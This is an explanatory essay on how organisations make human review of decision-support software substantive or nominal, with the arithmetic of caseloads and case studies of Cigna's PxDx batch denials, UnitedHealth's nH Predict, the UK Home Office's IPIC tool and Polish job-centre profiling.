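# How to organise work so that people really review what decision-support systems recommend

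## What reviewing a machine's recommendation takes

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Insurers use such systems to sort claims, hospitals to flag scans, banks to pick out suspicious payments, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial. Some run on machine learning, others on a short list of fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, classes them as partially automated in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because the software has already determined which data count and drawn inferences from them before anyone looks at the output. The paper concerns human review of the result, a safeguard that many laws and company policies use. Whether the reviewer checks the result or only signs it depends largely on how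 the employer has organised the work.

### How a case travels

Bail in Kentucky is an example. After an arrest, a judge decides on what conditions the defendant may leave jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) studies a period when the input included past convictions, pending cases and missed court dates. An algorithm used these facts to predict how likely the defendant was to miss court or face a new arrest, and sorted cases into low, moderate and high risk. From June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation to set no money bail (a sum the defendant must post to get out) in low- and moderate-risk cases. The judge saw the facts, the prediction and the recommendation before deciding.

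Albright stresses the difference between a prediction and a recommendation, both of which people tend to call the "algorithm". A prediction is an estimate, and a recommendation adds a choice, made before the reviewer sees the case, about how much risk is acceptable. Two agencies could therefore draw opposite recommendations from the same score.

People affected by a decision may be able to appeal once it takes effect, but a small number of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions are good. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that appealing is left to people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to contest it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that people may keep quiet because they fear being put at a disadvantage, and recommends checking whether a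 different judge really re-examines the case.

### Substantive and nominal review

Review is substantive when a person examines the evidence in a case, could reach a different result, and has the authority to act on that result. It is nominal when the organisation records approval by someone who has not examined the case. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, makes much the same distinction between substantive and "ceremonial" review, and warns that overload makes substantive review ceremonial.

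A signature doesn't show whether someone reviewed a recommendation or simply approved it. The override rate, which is the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers decide against, can raise doubts about the quality of review but can't confirm them. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases, and the EDPS takes this as a reason to ask how independent their judgment was. But a low override rate can also mean that the system is usually right. If it is right in 98 of 100 cases, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will override it only twice.

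Something close to this seems to have happened in radiology. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reported on radiologists who read scans for blood clots in the lungs with the help of a commercial tool. They agreed with it on 98.18% of negative exams and 93.75% of positive ones. Specialist chest radiologists then judged the disagreements, and found the original reader right in 88.7% of them. The study covered more than 32,000 scans, and readers overrode the tool in about 2% of cases, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026). People who get nearly nine in ten disputed scans right are not merely signing. (The specialists looked only at disagreements, though, so an error that reader and tool shared would not show up in these figures.)

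*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a second study of the same kind of scan, followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the tool flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped questioning its findings; the researchers say that the data fit either explanation. Over the same period, each radiologist's monthly volume of these scans nearly doubled, while patient mortality stayed roughly flat. The study also suggests that managers can't tell from override rates alone how carefully people review. Radiologists who hovered the cursor over 8% of the tool's alerts and those who did so for 45% agreed with its positive findings equally often, 81% of the time. The researchers suspect that the first group was bypassing the tool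 and the second was vetting it.

A high override rate doesn't prove much either, because reviewers may be replacing good results with bad ones. *Just AI Governance* therefore recommends reading the rates alongside the reasons for rejection, the time spent, and a qualitative look at actual cases. Legal tests of review, such as Colorado's, have the same problem.

### The reviewer's calculation

A reviewer with many cases waiting can accept a recommendation with one click. Examining the case takes time and effort, and disagreeing afterwards often takes more, since the reviewer may have to write an explanation, talk to a supervisor, and take the blame if the override turns out badly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applied this kind of cost-benefit reasoning from behavioural economics to people working with AI predictions. A reviewer who followed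 self-interest alone would examine a case only when an uncaught error would cause the reviewer more trouble than the time, effort and risk of looking into it. Harm to the patient or claimant would affect that decision only if the organisation, or the reviewer's conscience, gave the reviewer a reason to consider it.

The path of least resistance is the option that takes the least time and effort and carries the least personal risk for the reviewer. Personal risk is the easiest of these to overlook, but Albright's Kentucky study is good evidence that it matters. Judges there already had the predictions before recommendations were added in June 2011, so if the recommendations only informed them, adding them should have changed nothing. Yet decisions without money bail rose by about half among low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of the rise may have come from another part of the policy, which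 required judges to consider scores that some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright still attributes a 30–40% increase in marginal cases to the recommendation itself. The proposed explanation is that judges are blamed less for a visible mistake if they were following official advice. The results fit that explanation, although nobody observed the blame directly.

Overriding a recommendation is sometimes easier than agreeing with it. Green collects evidence that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. A plausible reason is that releasing a defendant who then commits a crime embarrasses a judge, while jailing one needlessly does not.

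Employers constantly change this calculation, often without meaning to. The most obvious way is through the caseload, the number of cases a reviewer must finish in a given period. Access to context also matters, because checking becomes slow or impossible if the evidence is in a different computer system or the reviewer sees a score and no file. So does the choice of which cases reach the reviewer. Triage sorts cases so that some get more human attention than others, and deferral is a rule by which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The EDPS warns against assuming that deferral will happen automatically, since a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over.

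Requiring people to give reasons can discourage them from disagreeing with a recommendation if the duty applies only to overrides. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. This may stop some bad overrides, but it also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. Asking for a short reason in both cases would narrow the gap, though it would take a few more minutes.

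Performance targets can prevent proper review even when the other conditions for it are met. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and staff formally reviewed the resulting debt notices. According to the EDPS, the staff had the power and the understanding to override the system, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as one of its principles for designing oversight that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career when performance is measured by the number of cases processed.

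### The capacity arithmetic

Time per case is reviewer time divided by caseload. Ten reviewers with six working hours each have 3,600 minutes a day. If 1,800 cases come in, each gets two minutes. Suppose now that reading a file takes twelve. The team can read 300 files, and the organisation has to do something about the other 1,500. It can hire six times the staff. It can select one case in six for a proper reading and let the rest through as what they are, automated decisions. Or it can accept nominal review, which is also what it gets if it does nothing. (At the insurer Cigna, the average was reportedly 1.2 seconds per claim.)

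For some tasks, a two-minute check is better than none. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models the chance that an error slips past a reviewer as a curve that falls steeply in the first moments of checking, then flattens towards a floor that further checking cannot remove. On such a curve, a quick look at everything can be a sensible use of time. The curve suits tasks where a glance already reveals something, such as confirming that a photograph shows a person driving. With a twelve-page medical history, however, the reviewer may know nothing useful until they have read most of it, so spending two minutes on each of six files is not equivalent to reading one in full.

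Even 300 cases a day is too many for the team. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when cases arrive at random, the average wait grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity that incoming work uses up. At 240 cases a day, ρ is 0.8 and the factor is 4. At 285 cases it is 19, and at 300 the queue grows without limit. A team that must read every file therefore needs spare capacity, and the organisation with 1,800 cases needs rather more than sixty reviewers. In the same model, as work piles up, a rational reviewer who isn't lazy still does best by letting more outputs through unchecked and spending less time on the rest. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review exists in name only once volume persistently exceeds capacity.

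In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, which is under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with their own ways of choosing which answers to check, such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades.

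### What a review is worth

If only some cases can get a proper reading, it helps to know what a reading is worth. A simple formula is

V = p × s × H − (1 − p) × w × K − c

where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, s the chance that the reviewer then corrects it, and H the harm avoided. The middle term is the expected damage from changing correct results: w is the chance that the reviewer does so and K the harm when it happens. The last term, c, is the cost of the time.

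Suppose, for illustration, that the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, a wrong decision costs $1,000 in either direction, and a twelve-minute review costs $8 in staff time. A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct results saves an average of $30 per case and loses $19, so after the $8 for time the review is worth $3. Nearly two in five of this reviewer's overrides are mistakes. Now suppose a triage rule puts 60 of the day's 90 errors into the 300 files that the team can review. The error rate in those files is 20%, so reviewers of the same accuracy save $120 per case and lose $16, and each review is worth $96 after the $8 for time. The other 30 errors go through unreviewed.

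*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for checking data that software extracts from financial documents. Accepting a result that is correct with probability q has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, where L is the loss from an error. Reviewing it has an expected loss of c + rL, where c is the cost of the review and r is the chance that an error remains afterwards. Review is therefore worthwhile only if q < 1 − r − c/L. If both kinds of mistake cause the same loss L, then r equals p(1 − s) + (1 − p)w, and the two rules coincide. A single confidence threshold for all cases is generally wrong, because losses, review costs and reviewers' skill differ.

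People tend to forget the middle term. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This term matters more as the machine improves. If the machine's error rate were 2% instead of 5%, the reviewer in the example above would cause a net loss of $15.60 per case.

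The correction rate s deserves as much attention as the machine's accuracy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviewers acting on AI flags for errors in US food-benefit payments. When the chance that the AI flags a detectable error fell from 80% to 60%, 17 jurisdictions could still reach the study's target with AI-only review. The number was also 17 when the chance that a reviewer fixes a flagged error fell by the same amount. Failed corrections still used up review time.

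How easily an error can be corrected also affects which cases to review first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI-written answers by the chance of error times correctability times impact, divided by review cost. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Sorting by risk alone and sorting by review value caught almost the same number of wrong answers, roughly 142 and 144. But only about 43 of those caught by risk were fixable from the available evidence, compared with about 102 of those caught by review value. The benchmark's rules decided what counted as fixable, and no human reviewers took part. The review-value queue also left out every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because such errors are hard to repair. An organisation that sorts this way should know which kinds of error its reviewers won't see.

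### Automation bias

Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Green distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They independently varied whether the grade was attributed to an AI or a human and whether it was too harsh or too generous. The study involved more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the grade was too harsh, the error that teachers left uncorrected was 22% larger under the AI label, Megalokonomou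 told PsyPost. When it was too generous, the label made no difference. Workload cannot explain this pattern, since the task was the same under both labels, and the teachers did not defer to AI across the board.

The bias can reinforce itself. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes that people learn the truth about an AI's answers only when they verify them, while unchecked use leaves a noisier and more favourable impression. This seems right, and it means that a reviewer who stops checking also stops finding out that checking was needed. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports research in which people who had come to rely on direct answers grew worse at spotting even obvious errors. The EDPS cites research in which exposing operators to system failures during training reduced the bias, though Green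 notes that it persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

### Green's critique

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that the problem goes beyond reviewers' lack of time, because the policies assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. Green also argues that this ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the officials and vendors who chose the system to the frontline staff who operate it. For example, after Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though, by the chief's own admission, the system was wrong 96% of the time.

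The first half of the argument is too strong as a general claim. The radiologists who were right in 88.7% of their disagreements with their tool could clearly oversee it, and Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many algorithmic errors. But *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way of qualifying AI agents for use in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies that found humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

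This is a reason to test human review, and Green does not propose dropping it. Under Green's scheme, an agency would first have to show by experiment, with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee the system. It would also have to publish the evidence, win public approval before adopting the system, and keep monitoring afterwards. *READY or Not* likewise treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. Airport X-ray software already collects this kind of data by inserting images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and recording whether the screener catches them. This directly estimates s in the formula above, and planting correct results among suspicious-looking ones would do the same for w.

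Testing reviewers addresses only part of the problem. A good reviewer can correct a system's mistakes, but some systems cause harm when they work as intended, and Green observes that better oversight would only make these systems harder to oppose. The EDPS partly agrees, and wants systems that violate fundamental rights to be prohibited outright, no matter who checks them.

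## Batch denial of health insurance claims at Cigna

Many US states require a health insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before it refuses to pay for treatment on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, employs doctors called medical directors to do this. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation carried out with The Capitol Forum, another news organisation. The reporters saw internal records and interviewed former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. They reported that software picked out the claims to refuse and medical directors signed the refusals in bulk, without opening patients' files. Cigna disputes this, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

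### From billing code to denial letter

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna hired in 2010 to look for savings, developed it with a team there. Refusing a claim in the usual way meant that someone entered it into the claims system, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so Cigna simply paid for them.

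Muney's team drew up a list of tests and procedures, each with the conditions for which Cigna would accept it. When a doctor's bill arrived, software checked whether the codes for the procedure and the diagnosis were paired on the list. If they were, the software approved payment. If not, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed it electronically along with many others. One former Cigna doctor described clicking "submit" on 50 claims in about 10 seconds. The patient then received a letter, with a doctor's name at the bottom, stating that the test was not medically necessary.

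Former employees said that the medical directors saw no patient records at this stage. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. The missing information matters as much as the speed. A mismatch between the two codes may mean that the test was pointless, that a clerk typed the wrong code, or that the patient had a good reason for the test that the list didn't cover. A doctor who sees only the codes can't tell which, however long they look. To disagree with the software, the doctor would first have had to find the patient's file.

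In 2014, Cigna was paying for every autonomic nerve test, a check for nerve damage that takes about an hour, without looking at the file. In a presentation that year, officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a nurse and a doctor had reviewed each claim, at a cost of even $200, Cigna would have lost money by denying it. Batch signing made these denials worth issuing. Cigna added the test, although officials had acknowledged in the presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience" and might leave patients with higher costs.

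So the expense of a proper review had protected patients with small bills, because paying those bills was cheaper than disputing them. A former official who helped conceive the programme told the reporters that some executives thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

### A hundred hours

According to the internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, less than one doctor works in a month. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken about 25,000 hours, or full-time work for 78 doctors over the two months.

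Muney told the reporters that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. The arithmetic supports this, but it doesn't show that Cigna couldn't afford the reviews. If a doctor's time costs an assumed $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, less than a tenth of what Cigna expected to save on each nerve-test denial. But the doctor would need the patient's records for the review to be useful, and collecting them may account for a good part of the few hundred dollars that the executives mentioned.

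Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but the number of claims alone suggests that doctors did not read the files. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, and 121,000 over January and February 2022. A doctor who spent 160 hours in a month on nothing but denying 60,000 claims would have had 9.6 seconds for each, which is eight times the disputed average but still too little time to read a file. Two other medical directors handled more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims in the same two months. These counts come from a spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx", which former Cigna doctors said recorded denials. Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about it.

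The spreadsheet was a monthly scorecard that showed medical directors how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Speed seems to have mattered in Cigna's ordinary reviews too, where doctors did have files to read. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, a medical director who had worked there for nearly 15 years. Day checked the cases that nurses had flagged for denial against guidelines, studies and medical records, and found mistakes. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the entry, which prevented an almost certain denial. But she was clearing fewer cases than many colleagues, and she said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired.

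Day also said that the company expected some decisions in as little as four minutes, according to a summary on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2024). The trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive reported her allegation that speed helped to determine raises and bonuses. Cigna replied that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. It also said that the dashboard that recorded the times was inaccurate, without saying how, and that it was reassessing its use. If Day's account is right, Cigna was treating the time she spent finding errors as poor performance, and the errors she caught would not have appeared on a dashboard that counted cases and minutes.

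### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) responded to "recent media misrepresentations" with a press release in July, and a spokesperson told the trade publication HealthLeaders that PxDx was "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments". Cigna gave its fullest defence in a fact sheet, where it said the software only matches the codes on a bill against published coverage policies and uses no algorithm, AI or machine learning. According to Cigna, PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. The company said it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.

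Cigna also says that PxDx does not stop anyone from getting care, since the check happens after treatment. Doctors can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code, and providers in Cigna's network should not bill patients for charges denied through PxDx. Cigna says that Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65, and other insurers run similar checks. At Cigna, it says, a medical director also reviews the mismatches and will discuss them with the treating doctor. The savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans Cigna administers. Cigna says it does not profit from denials and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

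Much of this could be true without contradicting anything ProPublica reported. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that failed, PxDx checked about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without delay. In an interview carried by the public broadcaster OPB, ProPublica reporter Maya Miller agreed that the system automatically approves claims whose codes match. But the 94% approval rate is no evidence of how carefully anyone looked at the other 6%. After publication, Cigna alleged that ProPublica had accused it of withholding treatment. The article had not claimed this, and it had quoted Cigna's own statement that the denials concerned payment.

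The claim about faster payment is weaker. It holds if the alternative is a manual review of every bill, but before 2014 Cigna paid for all the nerve tests without review, so putting them on the list could only add denials. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, made the same objection about PxDx in general.

The assurance about patients' costs covers only providers in the network, and the 2014 presentation had warned of higher out-of-pocket costs. As for incentives, savings may well go to an employer that funds its own plan, but Muney was certain that PxDx had also increased Cigna's profits. The comparison with Medicare leaves out a distinction that ProPublica draws. Medicare's automatic check stops wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds, and medical rejections are the ones that need a doctor. It hardly matters whether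 PxDx is an "algorithm", because a fixed list can determine a result as firmly as a machine-learning model can.

The dispute depends on whether the statement that medical directors review the mismatches is true. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details. When Cigna (2024) asked a court to dismiss the patients' lawsuit, it cited Muney's comments in the ProPublica article as the more accurate explanation of PxDx, because Muney had said that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. Muney also said in that article that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

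For a test that is useful only in certain conditions, a list of codes may usually give the right answer, and the published records don't establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. This may be Cigna's best argument, though the company makes it only indirectly. An insurer could openly defend automatic denial on these grounds, but it would then have to call the decisions automatic and give up the doctor's signature that many states require.

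### What the court has decided

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) takes its central figures, including the 1.2 seconds, from ProPublica, so it does not independently confirm them.

Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in March 2025. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) therefore contains few findings of fact. In Cigna's favour, the judge found no genuine dispute that PxDx had never been used on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna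 medical officer had stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' demand for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to the money. They were free to amend this demand. One plaintiff's claim under California's unfair competition law came too late.

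Two claims survived. Three plaintiffs could argue that Cigna had breached its duty to administer their plans faithfully, and two of them could also sue under the unfair competition law. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to make the decisions. Judge Drozd rejected this reading because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contrary to the plain language of the plan. California law already allowed only a competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the judge reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, as alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm. His reasoning comes close to a legal statement of the difference between substantive and nominal review, but it depends on facts the plaintiffs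 still have to prove.

In its formal answer about a month later, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It denied that PxDx was an algorithm and denied the allegations about the 300,000 claims and the 1.2 seconds.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and only two plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers were sharing witness interviews with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a parallel case in Connecticut over PxDx. On 30 October 2026 the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). They argued that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case, which is plausible when a typical claim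 is worth a few hundred dollars. Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna's response is due in January 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply in March. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027.

### When agreement becomes the target

An employer can also discourage disagreement without rushing anyone, by measuring how closely staff follow the software. UnitedHealth, another large insurer, has been accused of doing this with nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool predicts how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home, based on a comparison with earlier patients. It serves people in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and had later narrowed the margin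 to 1%.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it did not allow even one extra day. If it applied to the average across an employee's patients, the employee could extend one person's stay only by shortening someone else's. Either way, the employee would have to weigh the patient's condition against a target that their manager was monitoring.

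Such a target also makes the evidence about the software's quality unreliable. When staff end payment on the predicted day, many patients will leave on that day, and the prediction will look accurate. The override rate, already hard to interpret, then mostly measures how closely staff obey the target. A company that wanted to learn from its staff's disagreements with the software would have to stop penalising staff for disagreeing, and track what happened to patients who stayed longer or shorter than predicted.

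UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company described the tool as a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and said its coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That may accurately describe the tool's formal role, but staff with a 1% target would still have reason to follow its predictions.

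Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in the same month, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed them to pursue claims that the company had broken its contract and its duty of good faith, and dismissed their other claims. As in the Cigna case, the surviving argument rests on documents in which the company told members that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. The judge did not decide whether the target existed or what effect it had.

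### Why appeals don't make up for it

Both insurers can point out that patients may appeal. But Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. For 300,000 denials, that is 15,000 appeals. Even if all of them succeeded, 285,000 denials would stand without a doctor having read the file. Howrigon, who was not involved in designing PxDx, thought it was easy to see how an insurer could benefit financially from denying every claim and waiting to see which ones patients appeal, since many will grumble and pay.

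Nick van Terheyden, a physician living in Maryland, did appeal. He had bone pain, and a blood test in autumn 2021 confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 for the test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no previous deficiency, although it would have been difficult to document one without a test. Van Terheyden then went to an independent reviewer, who found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records and still reached the wrong answer, which gives reason to doubt that more reading time alone would have prevented every wrong refusal.

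KFF, a health policy research organisation, publishes better figures every year for Medicare Advantage. They cover requests for approval before treatment, so they can't be applied directly to PxDx, where the treatment has already happened. In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed between 11% and 12% of denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed just over 80% of the denials they appealed.

Of every 100 denials, about nine were reversed on appeal, two were upheld, and nearly 90 were never appealed. About four in five appeals succeeded, but the share of wrong denials among the rest may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Some reversals also happen because the doctor sends in a document that was missing the first time, which is not the original reviewer's fault. If everyone had appealed, somewhere between 9% and 98% of denials would have been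 reversed, and an insurer that relies on appeals to find its mistakes can't narrow that range.

Cigna could estimate fairly cheaply how often its unappealed denials are wrong by having doctors who haven't seen the first result fully review a random sample of them. A few hundred would be enough for a rough estimate. The sample would include patients who were too ill or too busy to appeal. Appeals also come late. A patient in a nursing home may have to leave, or start paying, before the dispute is over, and winning it won't give them back the weeks of care they missed.

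### What California and Arizona require

Cigna's argument in court shows that if a law only requires a doctor to make the decision, insurers have a lot of freedom in how the doctor makes it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. It bars AI and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and their individual circumstances. A medical director who sees only two codes and a submit button could hardly meet that standard.

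Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The word "individually" seems to rule out signing denials in batches. The ban on relying solely on a recommendation would apply to a nurse's note as well as to software, which is sensible given the errors that Day described.

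Neither law sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. An insurer could therefore replace one click for 50 claims with 50 separate clicks, show each file on the screen, and give its doctors ten seconds to read it. This would probably break both laws, since nobody can weigh a clinical history in ten seconds, but a regulator would need evidence other than the signatures to prove it.

Some denials are simple and may not need a fixed minimum review time, and doctors could meet the minimum by just leaving a file open. Requiring insurers to report how many denials each reviewer signs and how many hours they spend on them would be easier to defend. Judging by its scorecards, Cigna already has most of this information. A regulator would notice if one reviewer signed 60,000 denials in a month, and could then check a sample of the files to see whether the reasons given for denial match what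 is in them.

State laws also have limited reach. Drozd held that California's older rule on medical reviewers could apply despite the federal law on employer benefits, because the rule regulates insurance. But many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims, and federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules. Federal law also governs most of Medicare Advantage, so neither state's law is likely to help a nursing-home patient whose insurer uses nH Predict.

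## Immigration and job-centre tools that make disagreement the harder choice

Two government tools put smaller obstacles in the way of disagreement than Cigna's did. The British tool requires a written explanation from anyone who disagrees with it. With the Polish tool, the main obstacles were a lack of time and a supervisor who might object.

### A silent yes and a written no

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out migrants and recommend them for a particular decision or for enforcement action. An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that the tool had been running since 2019 or 2020 and covered adults and children, including removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers.

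The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting information about IPIC before the Home Office released any. The papers it obtained, listed in its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, include redacted manuals for caseworkers and managers. The group's main finding about disagreement, reported in *Automating the hostile environment*, is that officials have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but don't have to explain accepting one.

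It is harder to establish what else officials see. The Home Office refused to give specifics because migrants might use them to game the system, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, upheld the remaining redactions under an exemption for the operation of immigration controls. That may be a fair reason to keep the rules secret, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether officials know enough about a case to notice a bad recommendation.

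According to Eastern Eye, the government argues that IPIC makes the work more efficient by guiding caseworkers on what to do first. Critics replied that caseworkers might rubber-stamp its recommendations. Both could be right, since a tool can put urgent cases first and still make its recommendations tedious to reject.

The Home Office was still using IPIC in August 2025, when Privacy International asked the ICO to act against it and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban. The complaint is mainly about data protection, but Privacy International also argues that the design nudges officials towards accepting recommendations.

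Requiring officials to explain only their rejections has a practical benefit. If they keep rejecting the same kind of recommendation, developers can use their explanations to work out which rule to fix, whereas notes saying "agreed" would be of little use. In an enforcement system, though, this puts the burden on the wrong decision. One would expect officials to have to justify the choice that affects someone more, and accepting a recommendation may start action against a person, while rejecting it usually leaves their situation unchanged.

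Having to explain each rejection can discourage officials from disagreeing, even if the explanation is short. Suppose an official has six hours to review 60 recommendations, or six minutes each, and an explanation takes four minutes to write. Each rejection then uses up two-thirds of the time meant for another case. The rule also discourages careful reading, because the official knows before opening the file that reading it will lead either to the same click as not reading it or to four more minutes of work. The Home Office could measure the effect by dropping the requirement for half its caseworkers for a few months and comparing the two groups' decisions.

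### Three profiles for the unemployed

In 2014 Polish job centres began to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". The software used demographic information and answers from an interview that a clerk conducted at a computer. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the interview supplied 15 pieces of data. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose each answer from a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options.

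According to GISWatch, a report series on digital rights, each piece of data was worth between 0 and 8 points. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. About 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

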